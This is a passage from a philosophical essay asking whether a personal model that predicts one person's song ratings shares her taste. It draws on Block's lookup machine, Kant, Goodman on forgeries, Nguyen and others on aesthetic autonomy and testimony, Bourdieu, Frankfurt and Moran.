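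Watching the person for longer would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. They prove that for any behaviour, there is a planner that produces it whatever the person's preferences are, so every set of preferences is compatible with the behaviour. They add that an assistant that knows nothing about the person's preferences cannot limit its losses much. Whatever it does, its shortfall will be at least half of the worst possible one under some set of preferences.

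When explanations fit equally well, people usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the explanation. By this measure, an explanation and its reverse are about equally simple, since a program can turn one into the other by flipping the sign of the likings and of the planner. The explanation on which a person likes exactly what they do is close to the simplest possible, because a program can construct it directly from the behaviour. A realistic explanation also has to specify how strong each of the person's biases is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conjecture that realistic explanations are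 more complex, which they argue for but do not prove. All their comparisons assume a reasonable programming language.

An observer therefore has to assume something about how the person errs. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because nobody can deduce them from observation alone. People make these assumptions all the time and largely agree on them. For example, anyone who watched Ana play the top song every day would guess that she couldn't be bothered to scroll.

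Asking Ana for ratings does not avoid the problem, because giving a rating is also behaviour. Even the retest calculations assumed that her slips average out to zero, which is an assumption about how she errs. Suppose instead that she always marks sentimental songs down by a point because her friends laugh at them. Her ratings will be consistent and a model will predict them well, but for those songs both will be a point below what she really feels. Ana may still have definite likings, and evidence from inside her head might reveal them, since the theorem concerns only what behaviour can establish. But somebody would still have to decide which processes count as liking and which as habit.

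### A match on every possible song

Suppose now that the model outputs the rating Ana would give to any song she could hear, whatever her mood or health. What could the model still lack?

The case for answering "nothing" starts from the idea that taste is a disposition to judge. People tell dispositions apart by what they lead to. Two glasses made of different materials are equally fragile if the same knocks would break them both. When Ana's friends say that she has a taste for ballads, their only evidence is her verdicts and choices. If her taste contains some further ingredient, it never affects her ratings, and it is hard to see why anyone should insist on it.

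In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block attacks this way of thinking about intelligence but also gives a good example in its favour. Humans meet Martians, trade with them, enjoy their films, and cannot distinguish their behaviour from that of humans. Psychologists then discover that Martian minds work by quite different mechanisms. Block thinks it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that the Martians are not intelligent. It would be just as crude to deny that a Martian who loves all of Ana's favourite ballads has a taste for ballads.

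The weak point in the argument is that a taste is a disposition to *like* things, while the model matches Ana's disposition to *give ratings*. These go together in Ana, but they need not. Her brother might be able to state every rating she would give and still have a different taste, because he dislikes most of the songs she loves. A defender of the argument can reply that his other behaviour shows the difference, since he plays other songs when he is alone. But then the dispositions that make up a taste must include what someone plays, seeks out, hums and switches off halfway. Something that matched Ana in all of those might well have her taste, but a model that only predicts ratings matches her in very few of them.

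### Block's lookup machine

Block's main argument uses an imagined machine that matches a person's behaviour without thinking. The number of conversations that two people could type in an hour is finite, because English has a finite number of words and people type at a limited speed. A large team picks out all the conversations in which one side's replies are sensible, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say, and stores them. When somebody types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one and prints the next line. After each new sentence, it searches again for conversations that begin with the whole exchange so far. The machine would reply sensibly to anything, yet Block says that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it is produced.

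A similar machine could store Ana's taste. A three-minute song at CD quality takes up about 254 million bits, so the number of possible recordings of that length is finite, though it has some 76 million digits. Somebody with a perfect theory of Ana's taste could list every recording in a table with her rating beside it. The machine would look up a recording and print the rating, without comparing songs or noticing anything about them. It's hard to believe that this machine would have a taste, even though its table would describe Ana's completely.

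The most common objection to such machines is their size. Block puts it at 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. A separate paper by the same author as *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) argues that no memorising machine could pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by conversing with both. Block needs only the logical possibility of the machine, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. But size matters a great deal for Ana's actual model, because if nobody can build the table, anything that predicts her ratings of songs she has never rated must be doing something other than looking them up. Block also accepts that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems could have an intelligence of its own, even though people designed it.

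*Behaviorism and psychologism* replies to Block that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not the nature of its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. That is easy to accept for the table of songs, since it contains no answer to the question of why a ballad got a 3. Block could respond by adding conversations about the ballad to the table.

Another of his examples is closer to a personal model. He imagines a computer that calculates what you would type by working out the path of every particle in your body. It looks nothing up, and it could go on for years. Block thinks that while you do philosophy, the computer only calculates particle paths to mimic you doing it, though he admits this is an opinion that needs more discussion. Someone could reply that a simulation so detailed would reproduce your thinking along with everything else. But a personal model is far less detailed, and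 "it calculates what Ana would say" describes it well.

One way for functionalists to deal with the lookup machine is to agree that it has no taste. They hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, defined by what causes it, what it causes and how it interacts with other mental states. Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* describes a version in which mental states are the states of an abstract computer, all defined together by a table of inputs, outputs and changes of state. When Ana likes a song, her liking makes her want to hear it again, affects how she hears the next one and fades after too many plays. Nothing in the lookup machine is connected in that way. Ana's Martian would still count as having taste, because its inner states could play the same roles by other means.

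Some functionalists accept the consequence that Block finds absurd. They say that if they discovered their best friend's head was full of tiny agents imitating a person's mind, they would still regard the friend as intelligent, because inner differences that could never affect behaviour are irrelevant. This is consistent, but they would also have to say that the table of songs has a taste, at least if somebody extended the table to cover all of Ana's behaviour.

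### Must a judgment of taste be felt?

Kant's account of taste suggests a more direct objection. If calling a song beautiful means judging it by the pleasure one takes in it, a system that takes no pleasure in a song cannot make that judgment, even if it always gives the right rating.

Models now predict how a particular person will rate photographs, so the objection to calling a learned imitation the same taste can no longer be that machines get the ratings wrong, as people once thought they would. *Using Aesthetic Judgements to Distinguish between Humans and Computers* (Al-Fannah, 2018) proposed a test for keeping automated programs off websites, based on the belief that aesthetic judgment would be difficult to program. The test showed visitors nine pictures, such as a rotten apple among more attractive things, and asked them to click on the one that did not look nice. The objection now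 has to be that the right verdict, reached without pleasure, is not a judgment of taste.

Block's remarks about pain help explain why this objection is so hard to answer. A perfect pretender could show every sign of pain and feel none, so no pattern of behaviour guarantees pain. It is much harder to imagine someone perfectly pretending to be intelligent, because the pretence itself would seem to require intelligence. That is why Block had to invent such an extravagant machine. Pleasure is like pain, since an actor could praise a song, ask to hear it again and hum it for days without enjoying it.

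A functionalist can reply that the actor's behaviour is caused by a wish to seem pleased, rather than by pleasure. On this view, pleasure is the state that music produces in a listener that holds their attention, makes them want more and leads them to praise the song without any plan to deceive. Anything with a state that plays this whole role is therefore pleased. Ana's model has no such state, but a richer system might. Block would object that something could play the role without feeling anything, and his example of a head full of tiny agents is meant to make that plausible. Whether such a head would feel anything is part of the general problem of consciousness, and facts about taste won't solve it.

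Perhaps not every judgment of taste needs a feeling. Ana may rate a song 4.5 when she is too tired to enjoy it, because she knows how good it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia's looser test requires only that a judgment depend indirectly on somebody's feeling, and the model's 4.5 passes because it depends on the pleasure Ana took in earlier songs. But all of that pleasure was Ana's, so the model's rating looks more like information about her taste than a product of its own taste.

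Kantians and functionalists will both deny that a model that only predicts ratings has Ana's taste, Kantians because it feels nothing and functionalists because it has no state that plays the role of liking. Only someone who thinks taste is nothing more than giving ratings has to disagree. Kantians and functionalists would disagree with each other about a system that also sought out songs, became absorbed in them and grew tired of them, as Ana does.

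### Forgeries and differences nobody can see

Even if Ana and her model differ inside, the difference may seem unimportant if nobody can detect it in their judgments. Philosophers of art have long debated a similar question about forgeries. In the 1930s, the Dutch painter Han van Meegeren deceived leading experts with paintings he passed off as Vermeers. Dutton's *Artistic Crimes* describes Alfred Lessing and Arthur Koestler's view that exposing a forgery makes no aesthetic difference. The picture looks exactly as it did when everybody admired it, so its origin is a separate matter. By the same reasoning, if Ana's ratings and the model's are identical, it makes no difference to the ratings which ones are hers.

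Goodman disagreed. He argued that even if you can't tell an original from a forgery by looking, knowing which is which already makes an aesthetic difference for you. The knowledge is evidence of a difference that you may learn to see, makes your present looking a way of training yourself to see that difference, and changes what you look for and so what you experience.

Van Meegeren's forgeries are Goodman's best example, because non-experts can now easily tell them from Vermeers. *Goodman and Cavell on fakes* (Allesøe, 2018) sets out his explanation. The experts compared each new painting with the Vermeers they knew, so once they had accepted one forgery, it made the next look more convincing. After the fraud was discovered, viewers no longer counted the forgeries as Vermeers, and they had a set of van Meegerens to compare with the real ones.

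A friend who learns which ratings came from Ana's model could improve in the same way. They might look for ratings that stay too close to the crowd's or never change on a second hearing, and after enough examples they might spot a model's ratings at a glance. But if people mistake the model's ratings for Ana's over several years, those ratings will shape their idea of her taste, and the model's errors will become harder to notice.

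Goodman's argument works only if knowledge changes experience in a way that reveals something about the object. *Aesthetics, Experience & Discrimination* easily explains the change, using an example from the philosopher Kendall Walton. He imagined a society that makes "guernicas", reliefs with the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica* but with surfaces that stand out from the wall. People who knew only these might find Picasso's flat version, which others find violent, cold and lifeless. But experience can also change without revealing anything about the object, as when a comedian makes you hear joke English sentences in an Italian aria. Goodman's answer is that the new way of looking is justified when it leads to seeing a real difference. Allesøe also objects that sorting Vermeers from van Meegerens sounds like an archivist's skill and need not have anything to do with how good the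 paintings are.

Recent experiments support part of Goodman's view. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, review studies in which people liked the same painting less if they were told that AI had made it. In the online test they analyse themselves, 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was made by a human or by AI. Half of them got 60% or fewer right. People were 22.1 percentage points more likely to think that a human had made a picture if it was their favourite, and this was equally true of pictures made by AI. Thinking that a human had made a picture may have led people to like it more, but liking it may also have led them to think that a human had made it. The reviewed studies are better evidence, because the researchers controlled what people believed. They show that knowing a picture's origin changes how people respond to it. Lessing could accept that and call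 it prejudice, since none of these results shows that people learned to see a difference they had missed.

Goodman argues that looking can't establish that nobody will ever learn to tell two pictures apart. However long people have looked without finding a difference, there may be one they haven't noticed. Anyone who says the pictures are perfect doubles must therefore rely on something besides looking, which undermines the claim that looking alone settles all aesthetic questions. This leaves open why a permanently invisible difference should matter. But no observer has ever seen a perfect match between a person and their personal model. Ana and her model may have agreed on every song so far, but two different rules, the tune rule and the voice rule, also agreed on 300 songs.

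### A copy that stands still

Suppose the model learned Ana's taste perfectly when she was twenty. Ten years later she is bored with ballads and loves jazz, but the model, which hasn't changed, still gives the ratings she would have given at twenty.

Block considers a similar complaint about his lookup machine, which could not discuss news from after the year its programmers wrote its replies. He answers that a Robinson Crusoe who has heard no news for twenty-five years can still be intelligent, and that the programmers could update the machine occasionally. The comparison with Crusoe supports the case for the frozen copy only a little. Plenty of people still like at fifty what they liked at twenty, so an unchanging taste is still a taste, but the copy's taste is no longer Ana's.

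Updating the copy is more promising. Suppose that Ana's liking for jazz rises by *v* points every week, and that she rates one jazz record a week with a random slip of variance σ². After each rating, the model moves its estimate a fraction α of the way from its old value to the new rating. In the long run:

- the model's average lag behind Ana's liking = *v*(1 − α)/α
- the variance that her slips cause in its estimate = σ²α/(2 − α)

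If *v* is 0.05 and α is 0.2, the model will be 0.2 points behind on average, and the errors caused by her slips will have a standard deviation of 0.33σ. Raising α to 0.8 reduces the lag to about 0.01 points but raises that standard deviation to 0.82σ, so a rating she gives when she has a cold will strongly affect the model. More frequent ratings would help with both problems. A retrained copy could therefore stay close to Ana's taste while it changes slowly, though it would always miss a sudden change at first.

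But keeping up with Ana is different from developing as she does. Her taste changes because she hears new music, gets bored or argues with a friend, while the copy changes because her ratings have changed. Block compares his machine with a two-way radio, which gives sensible replies only because there is a person at the other end. The more often engineers retrain the copy, the more it resembles the radio. If they stopped sending it Ana's ratings for a year but gave it all the music she hears, its taste would stay the same while hers went on developing.

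To pass this test, the copy would have to learn how new music changes what Ana likes, as well as what she likes now. This is harder to learn from a record of her ratings, because many patterns of change fit the same history. Ana may have come to love jazz because she heard a lot of it or because she was tired of singing, and those explanations lead to different predictions about the next ten years. If the copy learned the right pattern, it could develop from its own listening without any more of her ratings. That would answer the objection that a copy stands still, but it might not remain a copy, because if it heard different music from Ana for ten years, its taste would probably move away from hers. Ana's taste would also have developed differently if she had heard that music instead.

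## Does it matter how a judgment of taste was reached?

In section 32 of the *Critique of Judgement*, Kant describes a young poet who is convinced that his poem is beautiful. Neither the public nor his friends can talk him out of it. He may go along with them because he wants recognition, but he still thinks they are wrong. He abandons his early opinion only later, when practice has sharpened his judgment, and he does so freely. Kant concludes that taste claims only autonomy. Letting other people's judgments decide his own would be heteronomy, or rule by others.

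The friends were probably right about the poem, since the poet eventually agreed with them. Kant still doesn't think he should have deferred to them. One way to read "merely" is that taste requires only that the verdict be the judge's own, even if it is mistaken. Whether it is the judge's own depends on how the judge reached it. By this standard, Ana's 4.5 for a new song is her judgment if she played the song and responded to it, but not if she read the 4.5 off her model's screen and repeated it, even if she would have given the song exactly that rating.

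This demand looks stranger if a very good model could have told the poet at twenty what he would think of his poem at forty. He would have had the better verdict twenty years early, and it would have been a prediction of his own opinion, not the public's. Kant would presumably still have told him to wait, because the later judgment became his through the practice that led to it.

In another of Kant's examples, someone lists the ingredients of a dish and correctly points out that a diner likes every one of them. The diner ignores the argument and judges the dish by tasting it. A personal model that predicts from a song's features works much like the person with the list. Kant allows that other people's opinions can raise doubts. Someone who dislikes a building that a hundred people praise may wonder whether he has seen enough buildings, and may rightly look again. Similarly, if Ana gave a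 song 2 and her model had predicted 4.5, she would have a good reason to play it again, but no reason to change her rating without doing so.

### Hearing for oneself and judging for oneself

Ana can fail to judge for herself either by not hearing the song or by letting somebody else judge it. The first-hand requirement concerns hearing the song. Its best-known form is the acquaintance principle, which the philosopher Richard Wollheim set out in 1980. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Testimony* (2024), he held that judgments of aesthetic value "must be based on first-hand experience of their objects" and that people can pass them on only within very narrow limits. Most philosophers relax this a little, because a good photograph of a painting is often enough to judge some of its qualities. Philosophers also disagree about what "must" means. Martínez Marín, in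 *Varieties of Aesthetic Autonomy*, points out that it could mean that a verdict without first-hand experience isn't an aesthetic judgment at all, or that it is one but nobody ought to make it.

Aesthetic autonomy concerns who does the judging. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Autonomy and Aesthetic Engagement*, uses two invented characters to distinguish it from the first-hand requirement. Brandon always rents the audio tour at museums. He looks only at the details it mentions, and he accepts its verdict on a painting only once he can see the qualities it describes. He satisfies the first-hand requirement because he has seen every painting he judges, but he never decides where to look or what to make of what he sees. Kate watches many films and thinks hard about all of them. She also says that *Justice League* is boring without having seen it, because she knows the studio's other superhero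 films. She is autonomous because her reasoning is entirely her own, but she breaks the first-hand requirement. Nguyen would reject Kate's verdict on *Justice League* and accept Brandon's on a Van Gogh, perhaps with some exasperation, yet he thinks Kate has a much better aesthetic life.

If Ana adopts her model's verdict on a song she has not heard, she breaks the first-hand requirement. It is harder to say whether she also gives up her autonomy, because the model learned from her.

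### Is the model someone else?

The case for treating the model's verdict as Ana's own starts with a comparison to Kate. If Ana went through her 300 ratings, noticed that she nearly always loves songs that build slowly, and concluded that she would love the new one, she would be reasoning as Kate does. A model trained only on Ana's ratings makes the same kind of inference more quickly. It contains nobody else's opinion of any song, and if her ratings had been different, its verdict might have been too. Using it could be like checking an old diary to find out whether she had thought a film worth watching, which nobody would call deferring to another person.

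But the diary contains a judgment that Ana once made, whereas the model predicts her rating of a song she has never judged. Her 300 ratings fitted both the tune rule and the voice rule, and the two rules disagreed about the saxophone ballad. If the model predicts 4.5 for that record, the prediction depends on something besides her ratings, such as an engineer's choice of which features of a recording the model should measure. Wherever the model goes beyond what Ana has already said, it relies on assumptions that she did not make and may know nothing about, whereas the assumptions Kate has to make are her own.

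Real personal models are also less purely personal than this one. When a model that started from the crowd's average predicts that Ana will love a picture, the prediction mostly reflects how people in general respond to it.

The verdict may still not be testimony. In the debate that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, a testifier asserts that something is true, and a model that only calculates ratings arguably asserts nothing. Its 4.5 would then be more like a thermometer reading, a measurement of Ana. Nguyen mentions the philosopher Aaron Meskin's similar view of ordinary recommendations, that a friend's praise of a film is evidence only of how likely you are to judge it favourably yourself. Friends usually mean that the film is good, so Meskin's view fits a personal model better than it fits them.

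Nguyen thinks taste calls for direct autonomy, which requires grasping the reasons for a judgment oneself. Indirect autonomy requires only good reasons for trusting the judgment's source, and it is enough when he takes the pills his doctor prescribes. Ana has indirect autonomy if her model has done well on songs it wasn't trained on, but she lacks direct autonomy because she can't say what is good about the new song. An explanation from the model, such as that the song builds slowly like her favourites, would bring her closer to Kate, though she still wouldn't have heard the song.

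### Aiming at the verdict, valuing the search

To explain why anyone should want direct autonomy about songs when indirect autonomy is enough for medicine, Nguyen starts with a puzzle. People try hard to get their aesthetic judgments right. They rewatch a film to check what they missed, argue about it and give reasons. Yet they refuse the most efficient way to be right, which is to ask an expert and believe the answer.

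Nguyen's solution depends on a difference between the goal of an activity and its purpose. He goes rock climbing to relax after a day of philosophy. His goal on the rock is to reach the top, but if he falls off and his head is clear, he has achieved his purpose. Many people also play games for a purpose other than winning. Nguyen and his spouse both try to win their board games. If winning were their purpose, they would read strategy guides alone, but neither does because a lopsided contest would be dull.

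He then applies this to art. A listener aims at a correct judgment, but the value lies in what the listener does to reach it, such as noticing details, trying out interpretations and going back to check them. The aim has to be sincere, because somebody who didn't care about being right could stop at the first pleasing idea and would have no reason to study the song closely. Deferring to an expert is therefore like taking a taxi to the finish line of a marathon, since the listener gets a correct judgment but skips the activity that makes aiming for one worthwhile.

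On this account, a correct prediction gives Ana the result of listening without the listening. As a substitute for listening, it would be no more use to her than the last page of a detective novel. It could still be very useful for deciding which song to play, and Nguyen doesn't object to that, since good recommendations lead people to things worth their attention. If Ana only needs a song for her brother's party, the result may be all she wants.

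Nguyen's later paper, *Art as a Shelter from Science* (2023), extends the account from testimony to inference. He suggests that people avoid both because they have adopted social norms against them, not because either is unusable. It therefore matters less whether the model counts as someone else. If it does, Ana is relying on something like testimony, and if it is an extension of her, she is relying on inference, but in both cases she has skipped the search.

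### Does the account need a reversal of motives?

Riggle, in *Autonomy and Aesthetic Valuing*, doubts that deference cuts engagement short. If Ana believes that a song is wonderful, she has every reason to play it, whoever gave her the belief. A rule that allowed people to adopt each other's verdicts might lead to more listening and livelier conversation. This is a good objection, and whether deference cuts engagement short is partly a question of fact that reflection can't settle. But it is a weaker defense of replacing Ana's verdict with the model's, because once she plays the song she can judge it by what she hears.

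Riggle also thinks that Nguyen undervalues having the judgments. Someone who woke up no longer believing that their favourite band was any good would be deeply troubled, and not just because they had lost an opportunity to think about music. If, as this suggests, people's convictions about art are part of their sense of who they are, then having a judgment matters as well as the process of reaching it, although it is doubtful that a borrowed judgment could matter in this way.

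His most technical objection concerns Nguyen's suggestion that the first-hand requirement is part of what an aesthetic judgment is. If every aesthetic judgment must rest on engaging with the thing judged, then saying that people seek such judgments for the sake of engagement just means that they want to engage for the sake of engaging, and the surprising reversal of goal and purpose disappears. Nguyen could avoid this by treating the requirement as another rule that people have adopted, but he would then have to give up his suggestion.

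The philosopher Stacie Friend gives a simpler reply in a symposium with Nguyen, which the Aristotelian Society's *Art as a Shelter from Science* summarises. She agrees that the purpose of the practice is appreciation but denies that people must invert their motives to pursue it. Ana's case supports her. If Ana plays a song because she wants to appreciate it, a number on a screen doesn't give her what she wants. The conclusion about the model therefore still holds without a reversal of motives or a comparison to games.

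Riggle's own explanation is that aesthetic life is a social practice in which people exercise two abilities together: choosing for themselves what to value, and opening themselves to whatever value is in front of them. Brandon may get a great deal out of his audio tours, which are often excellent, but he never uses the ability to choose. Riggle concludes that the first-hand requirement and aesthetic autonomy are one rule, that people should use their own aesthetic abilities. Ana breaks this rule when she repeats the model's 4.5, and she has little to offer a friend who wants to talk about the song.

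Martínez Marín argues for keeping the principles apart because perceiving that a painting is enigmatic is different from understanding what makes it so. People often do the first without the second, as when a visitor looks at a picture, judges it and walks on. This distinction seems right, and it is useful for thinking about personal models. A model that explained its predictions could improve Ana's understanding of a song without giving her any experience of it.

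### Being true to one's own taste

In *Aesthetic Testimony and Aesthetic Authenticity*, Bräuer attributes people's unease about adopting others' aesthetic judgments to an ideal of authenticity, the belief that they have a true aesthetic self which they should discover and live up to. His example is the musician Nick Cave, who used to listen only to his brother's records and, in his own words, followed him "like a sheep". Leonard Cohen was the first musician Cave discovered for himself.

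Some evidence suggests that people see their taste as part of who they are. Bräuer cites studies from 2021 in which members of the public imagined a change in their taste, such as going from classical music to liking only pop. They thought the change would affect who they were, even if they had said that music was not important to them. Earlier studies found no strong link, but their participants considered changes in other people. All of these studies concern what people believe about identity, so they don't show that anyone has a true aesthetic self.

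The account handles some cases better than its rivals do. In one of Bräuer's examples, Sally, who knows nothing about classical music, hears Beethoven's *Eroica* on the radio and thinks it is great, though she has no idea why. She does nothing wrong in saying so, but anyone who holds that a proper judgment requires understanding the reasons for it has to find fault with her. In another example, Pauline calls the *Twilight* novels a masterpiece because her dentist told her they were. She is passing herself off as a fan, but she isn't pretending to have good taste, since she knows that her listener despises the books.

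A personal model is a harder case than a dentist. Bräuer allows people to form an aesthetic belief if it reflects the aesthetic self they have discovered so far, or at least won't get in the way of further discovery. Ana could claim that her model reflects that self better than anything else does, because it has learned from everything she has rated. Bräuer would answer that she has not yet explored how this song affects her. His worry about further discovery is stronger, because someone who already believes that a film is beautiful tends to look for whatever confirms it. A model that has learned from Ana's past ratings is especially likely to keep her from noticing a change in her taste, since it will predict that she likes what she has always liked.

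He doesn't object if she says she would probably love the song. The model gives her good evidence for that, and her listener can tell from the word "probably" that she hasn't heard it.

### The case for taking the model's word

Philosophers who accept aesthetic testimony, known as optimists, think all this proves too little. They argue that people learn most of what they know from others, so anyone who wants to make an exception for art must justify it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects cases where the exception looks odd. Hardly anyone objects to believing that the dancer Nijinsky was brilliant, although no one can now watch him perform. People also spend considerable time and money on films and books that their friends have praised, which would be strange if praise were no evidence of merit.

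Some of the optimists' opponents agree that testimony can supply aesthetic knowledge and argue only that another norm forbids using it. Their best evidence is the way people talk. You can say that Lisbon is the capital of Portugal without having been there, but it sounds wrong to say that *Guernica* is harrowing and then add that you haven't seen it. Optimists have offered several explanations, including that calling a painting harrowing implies you have seen it. But a speaker can normally cancel an implication by denying it, and here the denial makes the remark sound worse.

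Other optimists admit that aesthetic testimony is weak and give ordinary reasons for it. Meskin blames snobbery and poor education, which make people's praise unreliable. Another explanation is that listeners can't check how reliable a critic is. A personal model does well in both respects, because it has no reputation to protect and Ana can test it on 45 songs before she trusts it. If unreliability were the only problem with aesthetic testimony, a reliable imitation would solve it.

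But a reliable imitation of Ana's taste copies her mistakes too, so a good critic may be a better guide to whether a song is good, even if the critic's taste differs from hers. Optimists also accept that testimony can't provide everything, and Meskin, who is one of them, says it may never provide aesthetic experience or appreciation. So both sides agree that Ana has not yet appreciated the song, though they disagree about whether she may believe the 4.5.

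### Nobody's taste starts from nothing

All these accounts assume that Ana has a taste of her own. But her mother played ballads every evening when Ana was small, and her friends later taught her to be embarrassed by some of them. If Ana learned her taste by imitating other people, it is unclear why a model that learned by imitating her should be any worse.

The best-known evidence for this objection comes from the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's *Distinction* (1979), which drew on 1960s surveys of more than 1,200 people in France about the music, paintings, furniture and food they liked. Manual workers and shopkeepers often chose *The Blue Danube*, while university teachers and artists favoured Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier*. Education explained much of the pattern, but family background mattered too, especially for things schools don't teach, such as furniture and cooking. Bourdieu concluded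 that people absorb a taste from their surroundings, mostly without noticing, and then experience it as natural.

The subtitle of Bourdieu's book, *A Social Critique of the Judgement of Taste*, is aimed at Kant. He thought the detached attitude Kant expected of everyone was really the habit of people with education and free time. If Bourdieu was right, the demand to judge for oneself may itself be something a particular class teaches its children.

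The surveys show only correlations in one country, and the respondents chose from lists that the researchers had drawn up. People of the same class, even siblings, can also differ widely in taste. But the objection requires only that enough of taste is learned to make "one's own powers" sound naive, and surely that much is.

### An upbringing and a training set

The first-hand requirement easily survives the objection because it concerns only the last step in reaching a judgment. However Ana came to like ballads, she has heard this one and might have hated it. The requirement therefore allows for the influence of her upbringing but rules out the 4.5 given without hearing the song. It is of little help with the model's own verdicts. If the model analyses the recording, it has had direct contact with the song, and excluding it would require arguing that analysing a song isn't experiencing it,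 which brings back the question of felt pleasure.

Nguyen's account can also allow for upbringing, because influence often leads to more engagement. Nguyen was happy with fast food and TV dinners until a friend introduced him to more interesting cooking on a trip. When he came home, he no longer enjoyed burgers. He liked fewer of the things around him, but he still thinks his aesthetic life had improved. His friend changed his taste by getting him to try things, and he did the tasting himself. A model that sends Ana unfamiliar songs influences her in much the same way, so the account excludes the model's verdicts but not its influence.

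Bräuer faces the same problem when he asks whether he is really living out his true self by buying yet another Sex Pistols record, if a different environment would have led him to different music. He sees that the ideal of authenticity fails if a true self must be unchanging and free from outside influence. He prefers a tolerant version, in which outside influences can help form the true self. If so, years of a model's recommendations could help form it too.

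Kant saw the difficulty long before Bourdieu. He says that taste needs examples more than any of our other abilities, because no rule can determine its judgments. He answers the difficulty by distinguishing following a predecessor from imitating one. Mathematicians still learn from the ancients, and nobody infers that they can only copy. A good predecessor leads others to look for principles in themselves, and they often find a better course than the predecessor's.

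That distinction suggests testing whether disagreeing with the source is automatically a mistake. For a personal model it is. If the model gives Ana's favourite ballad a 2, engineers will count that as a failure, however good a case someone could make for the 2. But when Ana disagrees with her mother about a ballad, the disagreement isn't in itself a mistake, since either of them may be wrong. Kant's poet could likewise depart from both the public's opinion and his own earlier one.

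The test admits ordinary upbringing and excludes the model, but it also excludes many human judgments. A teenager who would be ashamed to like anything their friends dislike is treating the friends' verdicts as the standard, and so was Nick Cave when he followed his brother. Bourdieu might add that when Ana rejects her mother's ballads, she is only obeying her friends instead, and sometimes that is true. Still, someone who has learned from several people who disagree can't match all of them, and has to settle the disagreements somehow.

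The test also does not exclude machines just for being machines. A copy that developed its taste through its own listening would pass, but it would no longer be an imitation of Ana's taste. It would pass because disagreeing with her would no longer count as an error.

The test shows a practical danger for Ana in adopting the model's verdicts. Her ratings are supposed to show when the model is wrong. If she gives a song 4.5 because the model predicted 4.5, the model's error on that song is zero whether or not she would have liked it. The model can then learn from that rating as one more of her judgments. Even someone who cares only about accuracy therefore needs to base some ratings on listening.

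## Does a judgment become one's own by being endorsed?

Ana borrows a verdict when she repeats her model's 4.5 for a song she hasn't heard. But people often keep what they first borrowed. Her embarrassment about ballads came from her friends, and she may since have thought it over and decided that they were right. Several philosophers hold that this kind of endorsement makes an attitude someone's own, however it arose. To endorse a liking or judgment is to accept it, on reflection, as one to keep and act on. If these philosophers are right, Ana can make the model's 4.5 her own by endorsing it. Their view would also explain what the model lacks, since it produces the number without accepting or rejecting it.

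### Wanting to like what one likes

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt published the best-known version of this view in 1971. Other animals have desires and make choices, but he suggested that only humans seem able to form "second-order desires", which are desires about their own desires (quoted on a Pomona College course page). Levine's *freedom of the will or freedom from the will?* gives the example of someone who wants a chocolate chip cookie but wishes they didn't.

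Tastes can be unwelcome in the same way. Suppose Ana loves a syrupy ballad from a film she despises. She plays it most evenings and wishes she could stop wanting to. She also loves a string quartet and is glad she does. She would honestly rate both 4.5. On Frankfurt's view, her love of the quartet is fully her own, while her love of the ballad is more like a craving she fails to resist.

Frankfurt called a creature a "wanton" if it has desires but doesn't care which of them it acts on. A model that only predicts ratings is not even a wanton, since it has no desires. An engineer could have it also predict whether Ana is glad to like each song, and those predictions might be accurate too. But the model would still only be predicting her endorsement, without endorsing anything itself.

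The standard objection is that endorsement leads to a regress. Ana's wish to stop loving the ballad may come from her friends' mockery. Why should that wish count as hers more than a love she has had since childhood? If the answer is that she approves of the wish, her approval is a third-order desire, and the same question applies to it. Either the series never ends, or it stops at a desire that we have no more reason to call hers than the one it started from.

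Frankfurt later answered that the series can stop when a person is wholehearted, meaning no longer divided about what they want. He compared this to checking a sum, where someone who has redone the calculation and has no doubts left can reasonably stop, even though they could check it again. The philosopher Scanlon noticed that this changed the subject somewhat, from a person's ownership of desires to an ideal of psychic health. Wholeheartedness does stop the series, but a person can be free of inner conflict for bad reasons. Ana might never have thought about the matter, or somebody might have made sure that she felt no conflict.

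### Predicting a verdict and reaching one

The philosopher Richard Moran gives a different reason for thinking that a person's own stance matters. His *Precis of Authority and Estrangement* (2004) distinguishes theoretical questions about one's own mind from deliberative ones. A person answers a theoretical question, such as "What is it that I feel about him?", by discovering a feeling that is already there. They answer a deliberative question, such as "What do I think about the chances of getting there on time?", by making up their mind, and to do that they think about the traffic, not about themselves. Moran calls deliberative questions transparent because the person settles whether they believe something by settling whether it is true. He calls an answer reached this way an avowal.

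Ana's model can predict what she will think of a new song, perhaps better than she can. This is a theoretical question about Ana. Only Ana can answer the deliberative question of what to think of the song, because the answer has to be her own commitment. If the model's output is "Ana thinks this song is excellent", it is right or wrong about Ana. If Ana says "I think this song is excellent", she is also making a claim about the song, and she will have to defend it if a friend disagrees.

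Moran uses Moore's paradox to show how closely saying what one believes normally goes together with judging what is true. "It's raining, but I don't believe it" sounds absurd, although both halves could be true. Similarly, Ana can't sensibly say, "I think this song is excellent, but it's dreadful," but she can say, "My model predicts that I'll come to think this song is excellent, and it's usually right, but the song is dreadful." Someone who expects a catchy advertisement to win them over is in the same position. Ana can therefore accept all the model's predictions about her without agreeing that the song is excellent.

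This distinction doesn't neatly separate people from machines. Ana is answering the theoretical question herself when she reasons that she always loves songs that build slowly and will probably love this one. A language model can assess a song's melody and lyrics and conclude that it is good, but this doesn't settle Ana's own judgment, whether or not it counts as the model making up its mind.

Moran's distinction works well for the judgment that a song is good, which people support with reasons. It works less well for enjoying a song, because Ana may be persuaded that a song is superbly written and still be bored by it. She has to play it to find out whether she enjoys it, which is closer to discovery than to decision. Moran accepts that people sometimes have to answer questions about their attitudes from evidence. Even so, Ana has to pay attention to the song, while the model needs only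 her record and the song's measurable features.

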